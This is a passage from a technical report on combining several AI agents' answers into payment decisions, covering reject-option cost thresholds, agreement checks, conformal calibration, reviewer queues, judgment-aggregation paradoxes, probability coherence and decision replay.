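- 5p for blocking, because the block is a mistake only if the account is genuine;
- 1 for a review.

Paying costs less on average than a review when p is above 0.95, because 20(1 − p) is then less than 1. Blocking costs less than a review when p is below 0.20, because 5p is then less than 1. The layer refers cases between these thresholds to a clerk. At p = 0.286, paying would cost 14.3 on average, blocking 1.43 and a review 1, so the layer refers the case. It holds the payment and keeps both claims until the clerk decides.

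The reasoning goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition. Under this rule, a system should decline to decide whenever its best decision has a higher expected loss than declining. In the simplest version, with two possible answers, either error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, so the system declines when the probability of either answer is between c and 1 − c.

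The layer's decision depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The uncertain correlation between A, B and C doesn't change the decision here, because any value from 0 to 1 gives a probability between 0.286 and 0.615, which sends the case to a clerk. Double counting can still do harm. When ten readings of the email were treated as independent, the probability was 0.995 even after D's mismatch, and the layer would have paid.

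If a review cost more than 4, the layer would never request one. Paying and blocking both have an expected cost of 4 when p is 0.8, and at any other probability one of them costs less than 4. The layer would therefore pay when p is above 0.8 and block when it is below.

### Running one more check

The layer can sometimes avoid a review by getting more evidence. Suppose the company asks the supplier's bank to confirm the account holder, and the reply counts 4:1 against the account. If this check is independent of the email and the register, the odds fall from 2:5 to 1:10, a probability of 0.091. That is below 0.20, so the layer blocks the account at an expected cost of 0.45.

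A reply that favoured payment by 4 to 1 would raise the probability from 0.286 to only 0.615, and the case would still go to a clerk. From the same starting point, evidence of 1.6 to 1 against is enough for a block, while a payment requires 47.5 to 1 in favour.

The company can calculate in advance whether such a check is worthwhile. Suppose the bank denies 80% of false accounts and 20% of genuine ones. The probability that it denies this account is 0.63. If it does, the layer would block the account; otherwise, the clerk would review it. The average cost falls from 1 to 0.66, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.34.

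### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are exact. If only 90% of the accounts with an estimated probability of 0.95 are genuine, paying into them costs 2 on average, twice the cost of a review. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the rule as inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that errors in the probabilities stop the rule from giving the best trade-off, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

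The company can apply the same idea by testing different pairs of payment and blocking thresholds on past cases. For each pair, it adds up the cost of wrong payments, wrong blocks and reviews, then chooses the cheapest pair. It should confirm the result on cases it didn't use to choose the thresholds.

A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between errors and reviews. To draw one, the company ranks past cases by the layer's confidence, then calculates the error rate, or risk, among the 10% of cases with the highest confidence, the top 20% and so on.

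If the scores are good, the first referrals prevent the most errors. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. Referring another 100 cases therefore prevents about 30 errors at a threshold of 0.3, but only about 5 at 0.05.

Overall accuracy can't replace this curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

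### Acting only on full agreement

A company without good probabilities can act only when several answers agree. Chejarla's Anchor and Check does this with the rules for comparing decision keys described earlier. One model gives the anchor, the only answer the program may act on. This model uses greedy decoding, meaning it always picks the most probable next token.

One or two checks then reach an answer by another route. The first check gives the same model a different prompt, for example with multiple-choice options in reverse order or a request to write down the equations first. The second uses a model of similar size from another family. A fixed function compares the answers and returns one of five outcomes:

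| Outcome | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | all answers are valid and every check matches the anchor | act on the anchor |
| Disagree | the anchor is valid, but a valid check differs from it | refer |
| Single fallback | the anchor is valid, at least one check is invalid, and no valid check differs | refer |
| Flagged single fallback | the anchor is invalid, but at least one check is valid | refer |
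| Invalid | no answer is valid | refer |

A check can lower the reported confidence but never raise it above the anchor's.

Chejarla tested the method on eight open-weight models from four families. Each model answered the same 6,000 questions, which covered school mathematics, multiple-choice tests and short factual answers. The anchors were wrong 23.6% of the time.

| Answers compared | Share acted on | Errors among these | Share of all errors acted on |
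|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor and a random sample from the same model | 84.0% | 13.6% | 48.3% |
| Anchor and another model | 76.2% | 7.7% | 24.8% |
| Anchor, another prompt and another model | 70.1% | 5.4% | 16.0% |
| The same three, plus the other model with the other prompt | 66.2% | 4.2% | 11.8% |

The three-call version therefore referred 29.9% of the answers to a person, and about two thirds of those were wrong. Almost one in six errors were still not referred, because all the calls agreed.

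Each stricter version prevented fewer errors per extra referral. Moving from the first row to the second prevented about 71 errors per 100 extra referrals, the next step about 34 and the last about 26. Ignoring the price of the extra call, the last step would still be worthwhile if an error cost more than about four reviews.

The type of check matters because the program can't detect an error that every answer repeats. Chejarla measured how often each check repeated a wrong anchor and how often it agreed with a right one. The ranges cover the averages for the six sets of questions.

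| Check | Repeats a wrong anchor | Agrees with a right anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample from the same model | 41–77% | 83–98% |
| Same model, another prompt | 27–55% | 74–97% |
| Another model | 19–44% | 67–97% |

Using another model exposes more errors, but also sends more correct answers to people.

The pattern of disagreement also helps predict whether the anchor is wrong. The anchor was wrong 45% of the time when one check agreed with it and the other didn't, and 79% of the time when both checks agreed on a different answer. A clerk with a long queue could start with the second group.

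### Comparison with pooled semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers vary. A program randomly samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates a score, which is zero if all the answers agree. Pooled semantic entropy uses samples from two models.

Chejarla used AUROC to compare how well the methods detected errors. The three-call version of Anchor and Check scored 0.852. Pooled entropy scored 0.849 with three samples and 0.852 with five. The 95% intervals for both differences include zero, so the test doesn't establish which complete pipeline is better. When pooled entropy used three samples and acted only on unanimous answers, it also acted on 70.1% of items, with 5.6% errors.

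These scores measure each method on its own final answer, which for pooled entropy is the most common answer rather than the anchor. When Chejarla had every method predict errors in the anchor and used the same confidence figure to break ties, Anchor and Check beat three pooled samples by 3.9 points and five by 1.5. The comparison with ten was inconclusive. Most of the lead over three samples came from using a different prompt and model, and only 0.6 points came from the scoring rule.

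Ten samples from a single model scored only 0.829 and cost more than three times as much as the three-call version. A company would therefore gain more from adding a second model than from sampling the first again. The main advantage of Anchor and Check is its simple record, although running the models again may change the outcome.

In the supplier case, agent D's mismatch leads to a referral under the cost rule and would also do so under the agreement rule. Without D, the agreement rule would pay, because A, B and C all return "genuine". The cost rule would still refer the case, because their claims give a probability of only 0.667 when the layer counts the email once, and 0.889 even if it counts all three readings.

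### A guarantee for the whole pipeline

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate, even if the agents' probabilities aren't calibrated. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three language models that debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option, and the system averaged these across the models.

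The method works as follows.

1. Run the whole pipeline on n past cases with known answers.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the pooled probability of the correct answer. A high score means that the agents gave the correct answer little support.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, keep every answer with a pooled probability of at least 1 − q.
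5. Act if one answer remains. If several remain, refer the case with the list of answers. If none remains, ask a person to review the whole case.

With 99 past cases and α at 0.05, q is the 95th score. If q is 0.80, the layer keeps every answer with a probability of at least 0.20. In the supplier case, it keeps both "genuine" (0.286) and "not genuine" (0.714), so a clerk decides.

The answers kept are guaranteed to include the correct one in at least 95% of cases if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. At α = 0.05, the method needs at least 19 past cases.

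The 5% limit on misses applies to all cases, including those the layer refers to a person. If the layer decides only half of the cases and all the misses fall in that half, 10% of its decisions could be wrong. The guarantee also counts all errors equally. If q were 0.60, only "not genuine" would remain, so the layer would block the account even though a review would cost less.

Wang and colleagues argue that developers should calibrate the output of the whole pipeline instead of each agent separately. This accounts for the agents' influence on one another if the pipeline runs the same way on past and new cases. The calibration guarantee covers a round of debate chosen in advance, but it may not hold for a system that stops as soon as one answer remains.

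The tests used 4,158 questions from eight subjects, with α at 0.05. By the last round, all three models had agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions and on the right answer to 3,434. The conformal method kept more than one option for 81.9% of the wrong agreements, but also for 31.9% of the right ones. It therefore referred about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones to people.

| Rule | Wrong agreements referred | Right agreements referred |
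|---|---|---|
| Conformal method | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Act if the top probability is at least 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top-probability threshold tuned on past cases | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy threshold tuned on past cases | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Simple thresholds did about as well, so the conformal method's main benefits are the guarantee and the list of plausible answers. When the only possible answers are "genuine" and "not genuine", a clerk learns nothing new from the list. The results also varied greatly by subject. In law, the method referred 97.5% of wrong agreements and 95.9% of right ones, so people still had to do nearly all the work. In mathematics, it referred only 11.4% of wrong agreements and 0.6% of right ones.

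Other methods limit the share of accepted claims that are false, which is closer to what a payments department needs. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, lower a claim's confidence when agents disagree about the facts, then choose a threshold that provably limits the expected share of false claims. With that share limited to 2%, their method achieved 71.7% recall, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges to improve the scores before setting a threshold, so the system can decide more cases at the same risk.

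### What breaks the guarantee

The guarantee can fail when new cases differ from the past ones. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives three examples: developers choose unusually hard test cases, someone updates an agent, or an attacker designs cases after seeing the calibration data. If the mix of cases changes only slightly, the company can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. After an agent is updated, the company should recalibrate.

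A calibrated threshold can become less reliable even if only the model's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) used the same models and questions but varied the numerical precision and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. When the settings were the same for calibration and use, the answers kept included the correct one in 90.2% of cases, close to the 90% target. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9% in one test. A company that must switch between settings can calibrate a threshold for each and use the most cautious one, but more cases will then be referred to a person.

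Contact between agents can have a similar effect. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that coverage calibrated on models answering alone fell from 90% to 74% when the models saw their peers agree on a wrong answer.

Fraud is particularly difficult because criminals change their methods in response to the company's checks. A guarantee based on last year's requests may not hold for a new kind of forgery. If random checks of paid and blocked requests show a rising error rate, the company should send more cases to people.

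### Staffing the review queue

Referring a case helps only if someone reviews it in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a standard formula for the average wait:

wait = probability of having to wait / (number of reviewers × cases each completes per hour − cases arriving per hour)

Suppose one clerk can review four cases an hour. If cases arrive at random and review times vary in the way the formula assumes, the average waits are:

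| Cases per hour | Share of the clerk's time used | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 75% | 45 minutes |
| 3.6 | 90% | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 3.8 | 95% | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 4 or more | 100% | grows without limit |

The company therefore has to set the referral thresholds and staffing together. If the queue overflows, *SARC* recommends adding reviewers, referring fewer cases or refusing the action by default. For payments to new accounts, the default should be to hold the money.

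Average review time can also be misleading. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can reduce the average time people spend on a task while making the queue slower, because a few failures take much longer to fix. Suppose a case arrives every 15 minutes on average, and one clerk spends 10 minutes on each. The average wait before review is 10 minutes. If nine in ten cases now take 5 minutes and the rest take 45, the average review time falls to 9 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 19.

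A backlog raises the cost of a review because each new case delays those behind it. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) prove for a mathematical model of such a system that the best policy refers fewer cases as the queue grows. If a backlog raised the cost of a review from 1 to 2 in the supplier example, the layer would pay above 0.90 and block below 0.40, so it would block the supplier's account, at 0.286, without a review.

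Criminals could exploit a payment threshold that falls when clerks are busy, for instance by flooding the company with requests. It would be safer to keep that threshold at 0.95 and change only the blocking threshold. Wang and Rachev also prove that if safety rules require people to review more cases than they can handle, no policy can both follow the rules and keep the queue finite. Their model allows only automation or review. A payments layer can also block a payment, which protects the money but delays more genuine suppliers.

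Reviewers may also make more mistakes when they are busy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) suggests comparing daily workload with error rates, then capping the workload below the level where errors start to rise. The company can insert cases with known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. The cap protects review quality but doesn't shorten the queue.

Assigning cases to the right people can also help. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimated which fraud analysts were likely to misjudge each case and assigned cases within each analyst's capacity. The method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the analysts were simulated.

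### How well people review referred cases

People often miss errors in an agent's work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of people using a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each. In the first, participants could correct the agent as it worked, but ten of twelve completed attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices ended with a wrong answer. A redesigned display in the third study helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

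A wrong suggestion can also mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

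Withholding the suggestion reduces this problem but does not remove it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians saw an AI's predictions except for conditions on which it abstained. This partly offset the harm from inaccurate predictions, but the clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI. They may have treated a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed that they understood it meant no opinion.

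*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that people did better when they knew the AI had deferred a case, but that seeing its uncertain prediction could make them do worse. It warns that these results may not apply to other tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on oversight uses artificial tasks, so a company needs to measure how well its own reviewers perform.

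The clerk checking the supplier's account should see the email, the register entry and the reason for the referral, but not the layer's preferred answer. The clerk should also phone the supplier on a known number, because rereading the email would only add a fourth reading of the same source.

The thresholds should account for the clerk's mistakes. If the clerk misjudges 5% of genuine accounts and 5% of false ones, a review at p = 0.286 costs 1 for the clerk's time and about 0.79 for expected errors. The total is about 1.79, compared with 1.43 for blocking the account immediately. At this p and these costs, a review is the cheapest choice only if the clerk is wrong in fewer than about 2.7% of cases.

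## Keeping several related conclusions consistent

A payment usually depends on more than one question. Suppose the company's rule is to pay if the account is genuine and the invoice is valid, and otherwise to hold the money. The layer then has to reach conclusions about the account, the invoice and the payment. If it decides each one separately, the conclusions may contradict one another, even when every agent's own answers are consistent.

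### The doctrinal paradox

Suppose three new agents, X, Y and Z, each check both the account and the invoice. They use separate sources, and each applies the company's rule correctly.

| | Account genuine? | Invoice valid? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority accepts each condition for payment, but a majority also rejects the payment, because the two conditions have different supporters. X and Y accept the account, X and Z accept the invoice, and only X accepts both. If there were a third condition, such as the arrival of the goods, each agent could reject a different condition. Every condition would then pass by two votes to one, even though all three agents opposed the payment.

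The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In their example, three judges must decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. Liability requires both a valid contract and a breach.

Weighting the votes doesn't necessarily help. If X has a weight of 0.4 and Y and Z have 0.3 each, both conditions pass by 0.7 to 0.3 and the payment still fails by 0.6 to 0.4.

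Combined numbers can also be inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly, but the medians don't. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging can cause the same mismatch. A layer that took the median quantity, unit price and total from several readings of an invoice could produce a total that doesn't equal the quantity times the unit price.

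### List and Pettit's theorem

Replacing the majority vote with another voting rule doesn't solve the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when the questions include whether each of two separate propositions is true and whether both are true.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for any combination of agents' answers, as long as each agent's own answers are complete and logically sound |
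| Anonymity | It matters how many agents give an answer, but not which ones |
| Systematicity | The result for each question depends only on the answers to that question, and every question follows the same rule |
| Completeness | The rule accepts each proposition or its opposite |
| Consistency | The rule never accepts both a proposition and its opposite |
| Deductive closure | The rule accepts whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted |

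The answers of X, Y and Z show why. "Genuine", "valid" and "don't pay" each have two supporters, so anonymity and systematicity require the rule to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "pay", which follows from the first two but contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "pay", but "pay" implies "genuine", which it has not accepted.

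For larger odd numbers of agents, List and Pettit add pairs of agents, one accepting everything and the other rejecting everything, so the three counts stay equal. For even numbers, they construct a tie between "pay" and "don't pay".

*The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) cites a later proof by Pauly and van Hees that giving up anonymity alone leaves only rules where one agent decides everything. Weighting agents by accuracy therefore does not guarantee consistent conclusions unless one agent's weight exceeds the combined weight of all the others.

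### What each remedy gives up

Each practical remedy drops at least one condition, and the choice of remedy can change the decision.

| Remedy | Main condition given up | Result for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the premises first | systematicity | genuine, valid, pay |
| Decide the conclusion directly | completeness | don't pay, with no finding on the account or invoice |
| Fixed order: payment, account, invoice | systematicity | don't pay, genuine, not valid |
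| Nearest consistent set | systematicity | three-way tie |
| Require more than two thirds of the agents | completeness | no conclusion |

The premise-based procedure takes a vote on the account and the invoice, then applies the company's rule to the results. It gives a reason for every payment, but ignores what the agents concluded about the payment itself. An agent can also influence the outcome by misreporting a premise. For example, Z could stop the payment by falsely claiming that the invoice was invalid, which would make the invoice fail by two votes to one.

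The conclusion-based procedure takes a vote only on whether to pay. Here it would hold the money, but a clerk wouldn't know whether to phone the supplier about the account or query the invoice.

Deciding the questions in a fixed order generalizes the premise-based procedure. The layer accepts each majority answer unless earlier decisions rule it out. If it decides the payment first and then the account, it must record the invoice as invalid, although two of the three agents accepted it. If it decides the invoice before the account, it must instead record the account as false. Whoever sets the order can therefore determine which finding goes on the supplier's record.

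The fourth remedy comes from belief merging, a field of computer science that studies how to combine statements from several databases or experts into one consistent set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that the distance-based version considers only sets of answers that satisfy the constraints. A common measure is the Hamming distance, the number of answers on which two sets differ. The layer adds up the distances from each allowed set to the agents' answers and chooses the set with the lowest total.

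| Possible set | Distance from X | Distance from Y | Distance from Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| genuine, valid, pay | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| genuine, not valid, don't pay | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| not genuine, valid, don't pay | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| not genuine, not valid, don't pay | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The inconsistent majority answers would have a total distance of 3, but the company's rule excludes them. Three sets tie for second place, so the layer needs a tie-breaking rule or a person to choose between them. If the layer weighted the distances by the agents' track records, the most trusted agent's answers would win without a tie in this case.

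The result also depends on how distance is measured. Duddy and Piggins objected in 2012 that the Hamming distance can count one disagreement twice. For example, X and Y disagree about the payment only because they disagree about the invoice. Duddy and Piggins instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set into the other. X is then one step from both Y and Z, while Y and Z are two steps apart. "Genuine, valid, pay" has a total distance of 2, against 3 or 4 for the other sets. This breaks the tie, and the company pays.

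The last remedy suits a layer that can abstain. An irreducible contradiction is one that disappears when any of its propositions is removed. List shows that if the largest one contains k propositions, the layer can prevent contradictions by accepting only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of the agents support. Here, "genuine", "valid" and "don't pay" form such a contradiction, so k is 3. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the agents share at least one member, so the layer could accept all three propositions only if some agent contradicted itself. With only three agents, the rule requires unanimity, so this case would go to a clerk.

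The company could also give up universal domain and hope that the problem never arises. If Z had rejected the invoice as well as the account, the majority answers would have matched Y's and been consistent. But the company can't count on its agents to disagree only in ways that avoid the problem.

### Which remedy should a payments layer use?

A consistent decision can still be wrong. In *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger separately consider how often a procedure selects the right conclusion. For payments, a simple calculation shows the danger of deciding the premises first.

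Suppose each agent is right about each condition 70% of the time, the agents err independently, and each condition has a prior probability of 0.5. If two agents report that a condition holds and one reports that it doesn't, the probability that it holds is 0.7. If the two conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The premise-based procedure would still pay, although the payment is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, and the cost example in the previous section required a probability above 0.95.

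Each of the majority's three answers is therefore reasonable on its own, because it is more likely than its opposite. The contradiction appears when the layer turns each probability into a firm yes or no. It's better to keep the probabilities of the premises, use them to calculate the probability that the payment is correct, and only then apply the cost thresholds. This works only if the probabilities are consistent with each other.

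### Four probabilities that add up to 2.50

Separate agents can easily give probabilities that are inconsistent with one another. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, gives the example of a system that had to predict which sector would produce the largest stock-market listing by a US AI startup in 2026. The options were infrastructure, model labs, applications and other. They form a partition, meaning that exactly one must be true, so their probabilities should add to 1.

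The system gave each of the four options to a different specialist as a separate yes-or-no question. Each specialist returned a reasonable-looking probability, but the four probabilities added up to 2.50. None of the specialists had the information that the options covered every possibility.

Such figures can lead to a guaranteed loss, known as a Dutch book. If the system treated its probabilities as fair prices for bets that each pay €1 if they win, it would spend €2.50 on all four and get back €1.

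A single model can also give inconsistent conclusions. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for forecasts about stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone could guarantee by betting against those forecasts. The forecasts were less coherent when the events had richer logical connections, and irrelevant details could increase the incoherence tenfold.

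Kotawala measures incoherence by the compositional residual, the straight-line distance from the assembled probabilities to the nearest valid set. In the example, the excess is 1.50. Dividing it equally among the four probabilities lowers each by 0.375 and gives the nearest valid set. The distance is therefore √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75, which matches Kotawala's 0.749 apart from rounding.

In the main test, Kotawala made each of four smaller models' own forecasts consistent, then randomly assigned the questions in 1,876 linked sets among the models. The combined probabilities were still incoherent for 94% of partitions. With a stronger group of models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the average residual on partitions fell from 0.118 to 0.072, but 98% of partitions were incoherent. Kotawala proves that consistency within each component is enough only if no constraint connects questions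 that different components answer.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask every agent about every option and average their probabilities. If each agent's probabilities add up to 1, so do the averages. But with four agents, this takes four times as many answers as asking one agent about each option.

### Repairing the probabilities

Kotawala compared three repairs that rely on language models against a mathematical projection, which replaces the probabilities with the nearest valid set.

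| Method | Average residual | Partitions with a residual above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.214 | 86% |
| Give each specialist web search results | 0.283 | 87% |
| Tell each specialist about the whole partition | 0.066 | 53% |
| Have a language model combine the answers | 0.028 | 15% |
| Projection | 0, apart from rounding | 0% |

The search and prompting tests used 30 partitions, and the other tests used 100. On the same 30 partitions, the average residual without search was 0.260, so search made it slightly worse. Each specialist learned more about its own option from the search results, but nothing about the probabilities the other specialists would give.

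Describing the partition helped, but each specialist still chose its number separately. In another test, Kotawala also showed the specialists one another's earlier answers. The average residual fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but all 20 partitions remained incoherent. When several specialists revise their answers at once, nothing forces the new numbers to add up to 1. A language model that combines the answers receives all of them, but its numbers aren't guaranteed to add up to 1 either. It made 7 of the 100 partitions worse.

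The comparison favours the projection, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program received the constraints explicitly while the models had to infer them from text. A stronger reasoning model that could call the specialists repeatedly removed all the incoherence in 200 trials, but it needed about 6.7 calls per option, compared with one for the projection.

For a partition, the projection usually subtracts an equal share of the excess from each probability. Suppose the four specialists returned 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. Subtracting 0.375 from each gives 0.325, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.175, which add up to 1. If a result would be negative, the program sets it to zero and spreads the remaining correction over the other options. For more complicated constraints, it corrects for each in turn and repeats the cycle until the numbers settle. The calculation is deterministic and takes about a millisecond.

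Dividing each probability by 2.50 would also produce a valid set, but the values would be different (0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22). The rule version therefore has to specify which method to use.

The layer can also use the residual to decide when to call in a person. In Kotawala's data, a threshold of 0.15 flagged 25% of the cases, including 91% of those where incoherence did the most harm to later bets.

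### Consistent but wrong

If the constraints are true, the projection can't increase the total squared distance from the true probabilities. But if the company wrongly lists "supplier" and "criminal" as the only possible owners of the account, the projection will divide all the probability between them, even if someone mistyped the account number and the account belongs to an unrelated customer.

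The projection can also make the best estimate worse. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) warns that methods which ignore the quality of forecasts may "steal" strength from a good one to improve a bad one. Suppose the layer, after a careful check, estimates a probability of 0.286 that the account is genuine, while a careless agent estimates a probability of 0.60 that the account is genuine and the invoice is valid. Logically, the second probability can't be higher than the first, so the projection moves both to 0.443. The careless estimate has raised the careful one and made the account look safer. To limit this, the layer can give reliable estimates more weight in the distance measure, so that the projection changes them less.

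Probabilities with a residual of zero can still be inaccurate, and Kotawala warns that repaired probabilities may be "confidently wrong". If a criminal forges both the email and the invoice, all the agents may conclude that the account is genuine, the invoice is valid and the company should pay. Those conclusions are consistent, so neither a vote nor a projection would change them.

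## Recording, replaying and testing decisions

If someone asks months later why the company held the supplier's payment, the company would have to show which claims the layer had, how it calculated a probability of 0.286 from them, and why it referred the case to a clerk. An auditor can establish this with a replay, which runs the same version of the rule on the stored claims without calling the agents again.

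### What to store

| Item | In the supplier case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outputs | the full text that each agent returned | nobody can check whether the software extracted the right answer |
| Parsed claims | "genuine" three times, "not genuine" once | the auditor has to parse the text again, perhaps with newer software |
| Stamped fields | the sources E1 and R1, with their roles | the auditor can't tell that A, B and C read the same email |
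| Reliability values then in force | 2 to 1 for "genuine", 5 to 1 against for a mismatch | the replay uses today's values |
| Rule and equality versions | version 1 of each | the replay applies a rule that didn't exist at the time |
| Reference time | the moment from which the layer measured the age of each claim | every claim looks older than it was |
| Agents asked | A, B, C and D | an agent that never replied leaves no trace |
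| Outcome and action | "refer", payment held | nobody can tell whether the company did what the layer decided |

The audit record in Anchor and Check, Chejarla's method for comparing several answers to one question, covers much of this list. It stores every raw output along with the model, prompt, decoding settings, time and number of tokens. The raw text is useful even when parsing succeeds. For example, if a reply contains no readable confidence figure, Chejarla's program fills in 0.5, and only the raw text shows that this figure didn't come from the model.

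Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a record good enough to replay a decision may not be good enough to judge it. Judging it also requires knowing whether the right data were available and whether the model suited the task. In one of the paper's examples, a transaction gets a fraud score of 0.62 because the system used stale data, when current data would have given 0.85. The log accurately records the data the system used, so a replay would return 0.62 every time. In the supplier case, the company should therefore keep copies of the email and the register's reply, and note when the register's entry was last updated.

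Solozobov also rates how much of a good decision record different kinds of system produce without extra work. Fixed rules supply five of six kinds of information, including the logic, the thresholds and the reasons for any referral. The sixth, which covers timing and integrity, needs added logging. Systems in which several agents delegate work to one another supply none of the six in full. These ratings are Solozobov's own analysis rather than measurements, but they fit a decision layer well, because the rule is easy to document while the agents' part of the record consists mostly of what the company chose to save.

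### Why rerunning the agents is not enough

A company that keeps only the prompts to save storage can't rely on calling the agents again to recover their original outputs. Chejarla showed this by repeating the calls for 9,600 combinations of model and question and comparing the two runs. The models ran with greedy decoding, which should give the same answer each time, but the commercial service that hosted them didn't guarantee repeatable outputs.

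| Method | Committed answer changed | Decision to act changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, another prompt and another model | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Five random samples from one model | 12.1% | 9.9% |

The first figure varied from 2.4% for the most consistent model to 12.3% for the least consistent. If each of the supplier's four agents changed its answer independently in 7.7% of reruns, at least one would do so in about 27% of cases. An auditor who reruns agent A and gets "not genuine" has therefore not shown that the original record was wrong. A different answer doesn't always change the action, since the program may refer the case to a person both times.

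The model itself may also change while its name stays the same, so recording the name in a log doesn't guarantee that the same model will answer next year. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules with nested exceptions. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's accuracy on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100%, although the prompt, test software and model name were the same and there was no new version number. The researchers' company sells a rule engine as an alternative to language models, but the point about model names doesn't depend on that.

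### What quietly breaks a replay

Even with every claim on file, a program can return a different result for reasons that are easy to miss in testing.

**Arrival order.** The results of Yager's rule and of pairwise comparison with a margin depend on the order in which claims arrive, so the layer should sort the claims once every agent has replied or timed out. It can sort them by agent name and content hash, but not by claim number if the system numbers claims as they arrive.

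When two answers have equal support, some programs return whichever happens to come first in memory. The rule has to specify an outcome for ties instead. For payments, the obvious choice is to abstain.

**Floating-point sums.** Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so two formulas that are equal on paper can differ slightly in practice. This matters when a score lies exactly on a threshold, as it did when the Conflict Resolution Tracer, the memory layer built by Jlassi and colleagues, compared agents A and D. Their scores were 0.75 and 0.80, and the required margin was 0.05. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the result depends on how the programmer writes the average:

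| Calculation | Gap between D and A | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the three components, then divide by 3 | 0.04999999999999993 | unresolved |
| Multiply each component by 1/3, then add | 0.05000000000000004 | D wins |

The Tracer rounds scores to 12 decimal places before it compares them, and D then wins with either formula. Rounding can still separate two nearly equal values on either side of a rounding boundary. Storing the weights as whole numbers, such as 693 thousandths for ln 2, is stricter because computers add whole numbers exactly in any order.

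**Clock reads.** In the earlier example of the Tracer's recency score, a new claim without evidence beat a 72-hour-old database record by 0.600 to 0.508. If an auditor replays the case three days later and the program reads the current time, the unsupported claim scores 0.308 and the record 0.472, so the record wins. The layer should read the clock once per decision, use that time for every claim, and store it for replays.

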